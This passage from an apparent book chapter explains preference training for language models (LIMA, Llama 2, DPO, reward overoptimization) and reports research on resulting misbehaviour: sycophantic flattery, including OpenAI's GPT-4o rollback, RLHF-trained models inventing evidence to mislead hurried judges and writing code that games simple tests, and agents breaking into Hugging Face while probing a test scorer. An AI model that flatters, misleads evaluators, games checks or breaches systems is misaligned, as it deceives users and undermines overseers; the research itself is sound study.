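*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) was a more direct challenge, because none of its training answers came from a chatbot. It fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a short-fiction forum, 200 were written by the research team, and 50 came from a research dataset. On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time. The figures were 58 percent against Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's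 Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It resembles OpenAI's view that InstructGPT's training unlocked existing abilities, but also implies that a few demonstrations should be enough to do so.

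The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The two models were built on different pretrained models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The percentages also count ties as successes for LIMA, and people preferred GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time. LIMA's training data also reflected some human preferences. For 550 of the 1,000 examples, the researchers picked answers or stories that forum users had voted for, which is an inexpensive form of the filtering that OpenAI did in FeedME.

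LIMA was also less reliable than a product needs to be. It failed to meet the requirements of 6 of the 50 prompts that Zhou and colleagues examined closely. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Its training set contained just 13 examples of how to handle such requests. More might have helped, but the experiment did not show whether demonstrations alone could have made LIMA as dependable as its competitors.

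### Meta's change of mind

Meta, which had supplied the pretrained models for these experiments, took the more expensive route itself. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, including versions trained for conversation, with up to 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that no open model was yet a suitable substitute for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude, which companies had heavily fine-tuned to match human preferences. They measured successive versions of their own model against ChatGPT.

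Touvron and colleagues began with demonstrations, setting aside millions of examples from public datasets and collecting 27,540 better ones from paid annotators. They checked 180 of the annotators' answers against the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often as good. More demonstrations of the same quality would presumably have taught the model little, so they shifted their effort to comparisons.

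For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. The researchers used pairs instead of InstructGPT's longer rankings to cover a wider variety of prompts. They gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Each batch included answers from the latest models, to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed.

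The four-point scale let Meta address a weakness of earlier reward models, which learned which answer people preferred but not by how much. Meta added a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The margin is large when the annotator found the preferred answer significantly better and small when the two were close. A score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so with the margin, training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs that differed clearly.

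Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The safety score determined the reward for prompts that the researchers had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. The helpfulness score determined the reward for all other answers. The helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences on 81 percent of the pairs where annotators saw a significant difference, but on only 55 percent of the pairs where they saw almost no difference.

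The researchers then produced five successive versions of the chat model, using rejection sampling for most of them. In this method, the current model writes several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one with the highest reward. This is close to FeedME, except that a reward model replaces the labelers and the process is repeated. They added PPO on top only after the fourth version. They sampled only from the largest model and trained the smaller ones to copy its selected answers.

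As a side effect of repeated selection, the third version, which trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues largely fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

The PPO stage ran for only 200 to 400 rounds. For the largest model, each round took about five and a half minutes, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. That model's KL penalty coefficient was 0.005, a quarter of InstructGPT's.

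On about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36 percent of the time and ChatGPT 32.5 percent of the time, and they called the other 31.5 percent ties. Leaving coding and reasoning out of the prompts helped Llama 2. Its pretrained model had solved 30 percent of the problems on a standard coding test, compared with 48 percent for GPT-3.5.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that they had changed their minds about reinforcement learning. Many of them had initially preferred supervised training, because a demonstration contains more information than a choice between two answers. Reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" and was known for instability. They came to find it highly effective, particularly given how little money and time it took. They gave the familiar explanation that people judge answers better than they write them, and added that the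 worst answers gradually disappeared during training.

This is valuable testimony from people who had expected the opposite, but it isn't a controlled test, because Meta never collected an equally expensive set of demonstrations to measure against its preference comparisons. Since the first four versions used only rejection sampling, much of the improvement came from collecting comparisons and selecting answers, not from PPO. Touvron and colleagues nevertheless count rejection sampling as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

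### Training without a reward model

Few other developers had the resources for this procedure. PPO as OpenAI used it needs four networks: the policy, a fixed copy of the supervised model, the reward model and the value function. The policy must also keep generating new answers during training. At Meta, the software used to spread a large model over many processors slowed generation about twentyfold until engineers found a workaround.

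Rafailov and colleagues had published a much simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), in May 2023. It starts from the formula already given for the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^* = \rho\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels out:

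$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, and adjust it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

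This is the usual reward-model loss, with $\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$ in place of the score. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, so fitting it to the comparisons also trains the policy.

At the start, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the same, so the formula predicts that people will choose each answer half the time, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose labelers actually choose one kind of answer 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy must make that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other than before. The change per token is small. If both answers are 50 tokens long, it's roughly enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred answer by about 10 percent and lower the probability of each token in the other by about 10 percent.

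The gradient of the loss shows how training does this:

$$-\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step is scaled by a factor that is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is ahead by 1, and 0.05 once it is ahead by 3, so training concentrates on the comparisons the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

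DPO needs only two of PPO's four networks, and the policy generates no text during training. A developer can compute the supervised model's probabilities once, in advance, and then remove that network too. Training is much like supervised fine-tuning on pairs of answers, which many groups already had the software and experience to do. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making the work significantly less complex and training more stable.

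DPO also performed well in its first tests. On OpenAI's Reddit data, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 36 percent of the time and PPO's 26 percent, with each method at its best setting.

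These tests used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO side may have been weak. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO-trained model but found no settings at which it beat a plain pretrained model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. This is better evidence that outsiders found PPO hard to use than that DPO beats well-tuned PPO. Training a reward model first also did better in the later experiments by Swamy and colleagues.

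DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while Meta kept collecting new ones on its latest models. A developer can repeat DPO with new comparisons, but this brings back much of the expense of human judgement. DPO was attractive mainly because even a small group could use it, particularly if someone else had already paid for the comparisons.

### Public comparisons and hired judges

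Rafailov and colleagues did not need anyone to label new training data, though people still had to check the results. They took their training comparisons for summaries from OpenAI and those for dialogue from Anthropic. They also used TRLX, an open software library for RLHF, and a supervised summarization model that the library's developers had published.

By mid-2023 there were many public comparisons to choose from. Touvron and colleagues listed these alongside Meta's own:

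| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 1,038,480 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 |
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 3.9 |

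Only Anthropic's public datasets contained multi-turn conversations, so their release mattered more for chatbots than their size suggests. Meta trained its first reward models on public data while it waited for its own annotations. It kept some of the public data in the final mix because the data did no harm and might keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. In July 2023, the Vicuna team published another 33,000 conversations with human preferences.

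Small groups could use public data instead of hiring judges, but a company that wanted comparisons of its own model's answers still had to pay for them. In Meta's data, the average answer was 234 tokens long. At a normal reading speed, one person would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work, to read both answers in all 1.4 million comparisons once. This estimate excludes the time spent writing the prompts, reading earlier turns and deciding which answer was better. WebGPT's comparisons had taken about 3,600 hours in total.

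Specialist firms do work on this scale, and Lambert describes a large industry of companies that provide RLHF and related training as a service. Touvron and colleagues found that demonstrations from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, and they warned developers to check the data even when a vendor collects it.

The judges' working conditions matter for the same reason. Search Engine Journal reported that Ed Stackhouse, a Bard contractor at the labelling company Appen, warned the US Congress in a letter that the speed required of reviewers could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Google answered that it tested its products rigorously and did not rely only on human evaluators. This is one worker's view, but OpenAI may have had a milder form of the problem in 2019, when judges rewarded copied summaries.

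### The preference stage in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers and the basics of following instructions. Preference training, by RLHF or a related method such as DPO, then shapes the model's style and other qualities that are hard to define, and improves its abilities to a lesser extent. Lambert acknowledges that preference training costs far more than supervised fine-tuning, and that many papers after ChatGPT seemed to show that a limited set of demonstrations could replace it. He writes that as research matured, developers repeatedly found that they couldn't easily do without it.

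The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, for example by running its code or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known one. In Lambert's account, Tülu 3 added it to the training of an instruction-following model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a much larger scale to train its reasoning model R1. It avoids the reward model's mistakes about which answers people would prefer, but it works only where a program can check the answer. That excludes most of the requests that OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground in 2021, such as those for stories, advertisements and ideas.

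## What changes when a model is trained for approval

For most requests, developers still train models on predictions of what people will prefer. People sometimes prefer the worse of two answers, and reward models sometimes mispredict their choices. In both cases, training on the reward pushes a model toward the overrated answer. Imitation training doesn't do this, because its loss doesn't depend on how people rate an answer.

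Suppose that 60 percent of the example answers to a question are correct, 39 percent are obviously wrong, and 1 percent are wrong but persuasive. A perfect imitator gives the persuasive wrong answer 1 percent of the time, however many people it would fool. Now suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 1, the obviously wrong one −1, and the persuasive wrong one 1.2. The 0.2 difference between the top two scores means people would choose the persuasive answer over the correct one 55 percent of the time. With InstructGPT's penalty coefficient of 0.02, the best policy gives the persuasive wrong answer 99.7 percent of the time.

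Applying the same judgements less strongly does less damage. Fine-tuning once on everything except the obviously wrong answers raises the frequency of the persuasive wrong answer from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Best-of-64 sampling returns it 47 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 64 samples contains it. This can happen without the model aiming to deceive anyone, because the persuasive wrong answer is favoured for its slightly higher score.

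### Overoptimization

In practice, training stops short of the ideal policy, so developers need to know how far they can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" standard, and defined true quality as the score it gave. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 percent of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

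The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the strength of overoptimization, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, best-of-n would achieve its largest gain by choosing from about 150 answers, and choosing from 22,000 would reduce that gain by a quarter.

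Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

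Two kinds of error could produce these curves. The first is random noise in the reward model's score. If the score is the true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any increase in the score is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. The decline probably comes from the second kind, which appears when the policy starts writing answers unlike any the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

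In these experiments, the KL penalty gave no more protection than ending the training early would have. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just made it stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, but it would explain why people rated InstructGPT highest at a moderate penalty.

Collecting fresh comparisons seems a better defence. If a developer covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, training a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, that gain is $b\,d$, so five rounds would multiply it by 2.6. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, but it supports the weekly updates that Anthropic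 and Meta used.

More comparisons within one round bring smaller returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

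where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about 40 percent. In their theory, comparisons can identify good answers only among those compared, and the best of a set of random draws improves very slowly as the set grows. The theory treats each answer's quality as independent of every other's, which is unrealistic, yet the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the measured results. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights the policy's answers, so PPO may behave somewhat differently.

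Both studies measure only the gap between a reward model and the judge it learned from. Neither can detect the judge's mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition.

### Sycophancy

Human judges sometimes favor an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument, poem or piece of mathematics more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.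 When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether human judgements encourage this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people chose. It was right 71 percent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than 6 percentage points. Anthropic's way of collecting the data may have contributed, because the crowdworkers who judged the answers were also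 the users who had written the messages.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above an unexplained correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

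Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' errors during reinforcement learning against its preference model. However, using the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

A much more public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

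Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, reinforcement learning had been suppressing sycophancy until the company changed the rewards.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small number of users relied on their ratings, preferences and usage. A trial that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

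### Where sycophancy begins

Two studies from 2026 dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it, another how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and a third how often it validated users or avoided direct advice on personal matters. Averaged over the three families, the rates were:

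| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or avoids direct advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In one model family, agreement with users' opinions rose most at a later stage, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly the training data produced it. Supervised and preference data produced it about equally per example, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples.

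These results weaken the claim that preference training causes sycophancy, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Preference-trained models wrote much of the supervised data, so the open models may have copied sycophancy that those models had learned from human judges, much as Alpaca copied text-davinci-003's style. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also evoked the sycophantic pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. None of the three went through the kind of reinforcement learning against a reward model that OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

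In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. When a claim about the answer appears before the question, every pretrained model they tested shifts toward it, and shifts more if the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. Imitation should produce this pattern, because in ordinary documents an expert's statement is a good clue to the claims that follow.

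The second kind appears when a user objects after the model has answered. When the objection gave no reason or alternative, pretrained models mostly kept their answer. All the models with further training gave it up more often, including those given only supervised fine-tuning. The 68 percent in the table seems to contradict this, but Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to detailed arguments and citations. A pretrained model may yield to these as it would to a professor's claim, whereas models learn to give in to mere displeasure when they are trained to be assistants.

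### More convincing without being more correct

Agreement is fairly easy to recognize once someone looks for it, but a model that argues well for a wrong answer is harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The starting models had learned by imitation, so this compares the two kinds of training fairly directly.

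Researchers trained a language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They did this in two ways, once with a reward model built from evaluators' judgements on this task and once with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained another model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People then judged whether the answers or programs were correct, and received a bonus for judging correctly. They accepted the models' work more often after the models were trained, although it was hardly more correct.

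| Task and source of reward | Rise in acceptance | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the worst case, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than if they had tossed a coin, which would be wrong about half the time. On questions that model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 41 percent of the earlier answers and 65 percent of the later ones. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

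The judges had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward also nearly guaranteed the result, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues defended that choice with a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. People's verdicts correlated with the reward at 0.59 and with each other at 0.63. Because of the time limit, the results apply best to hurried judges. The Bard contractor's complaint to Congress about the speed required of reviewers suggests that such judges also produce real training data.

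The researchers tried to detect the misleading answers by examining the models' internal activity. Their method did no better than chance, although it had almost perfectly separated good from bad outputs in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a hidden signal. Methods that catch deliberately planted deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

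### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. Training a model to imitate text encourages calibration, because the model learns to match the frequencies in the text. Training it for reward pushes the probability of the favored answer toward 100 percent, even if the available information justifies only 70 percent.

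OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the finished model much less so. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in two open models trained with DPO, each of which was worse calibrated than its three corrected versions. Even temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities by a single factor, helped. That would be expected if much of the problem is general overconfidence, which is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge.

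Yao and colleagues likewise found that further training widened the gap in probability between a model's own answer and the alternatives. But when a user objected and named another answer, most of these models abandoned answers with a wide gap almost as readily as those with a narrow one, so a high probability was a poor guide to whether a model would keep its answer. InstructGPT, however, hedged on simple questions, so training for approval can make a model's wording less confident even as the underlying probabilities become more so.

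Training for approval also makes a model's outputs less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than supervised models did, but produced considerably less varied outputs. This may do no harm when the question is factual, but it is a real loss when users want stories or lists of ideas. Judges who see only two answers at a time can't notice that many other users got almost the same one. Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, since text-davinci-002 was trained without it and also gave a narrower range of answers.

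### Whether imitation is safer

These findings make imitation somewhat appealing as a safety measure. A model trained to imitate people gives answers close to what people write, and people have long experience with one another's errors and tricks. Its training does not reward it for finding answers outside that range that please or fool a judge. Developers who understand the text it learned from can roughly predict its faults.

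But people write many things that are false, prejudiced or manipulative, and a model trained to imitate them reproduces these faults. GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, and the pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested gave answers that matched the user's opinion 72 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have been neutral. It is also harder to train a model to refuse harmful requests through imitation, because demonstrations, unlike comparisons, don't penalize the bad answers it gives. Imitation also no longer guarantees human-like behaviour, because developers now take so many demonstrations from other models.

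Defenders of RLHF can also point out that InstructGPT was scored on a single answer and got no credit for anything that happened later, so training gave it no reason to make one answer worse to gain an advantage in the next. The KL penalty was meant as a second protection, but it looks weak after experiments by Gao and colleagues. They also thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

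In his 2024 interview with Patel, John Schulman considered RLHF fairly safe because the model aims only to produce text that people will approve of. He added that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to do strange things while working towards its final result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This doesn't show that RLHF caused their behaviour.

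### The argument over developing it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on 25 January 2023, Paul Christiano described the simplest plausible strategy for alignment, in which people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences and developers train the model to take the actions that people rate highly. He expected simple versions of this strategy to run into difficulties and perhaps to be unworkable. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it was able to do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it.

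Christiano argued for working on RLHF as a starting point for studying these problems. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a survey, quotes him describing RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. These included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Christiano did not think that all research on RLHF was beneficial, and he rejected treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

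The critic who credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success thought it had done far more harm than Christiano acknowledged. The critic argued that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. On this view, safety researchers had helped turn language models into a commercial product and so shortened the time left to make AI safe.

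Another commenter doubted that RLHF's development had depended on the safety researchers. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so the commenter thought he would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. The commenter also made a different criticism of the early work, that most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3, so starting early had gained less than its supporters hoped.

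The $10 billion figure was a guess that assumes ChatGPT greatly increased investment, RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and nobody else would have developed the method soon. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is doubtful because much else contributed to ChatGPT's appeal. As for the third, Anthropic and DeepMind had drawn on OpenAI's earlier work for their own assistants, so the safety researchers probably brought the method forward, though by an unknown amount. The critic was likely right that the researchers' work helped to commercialize language models, but the estimate overstates RLHF's share of the effect.
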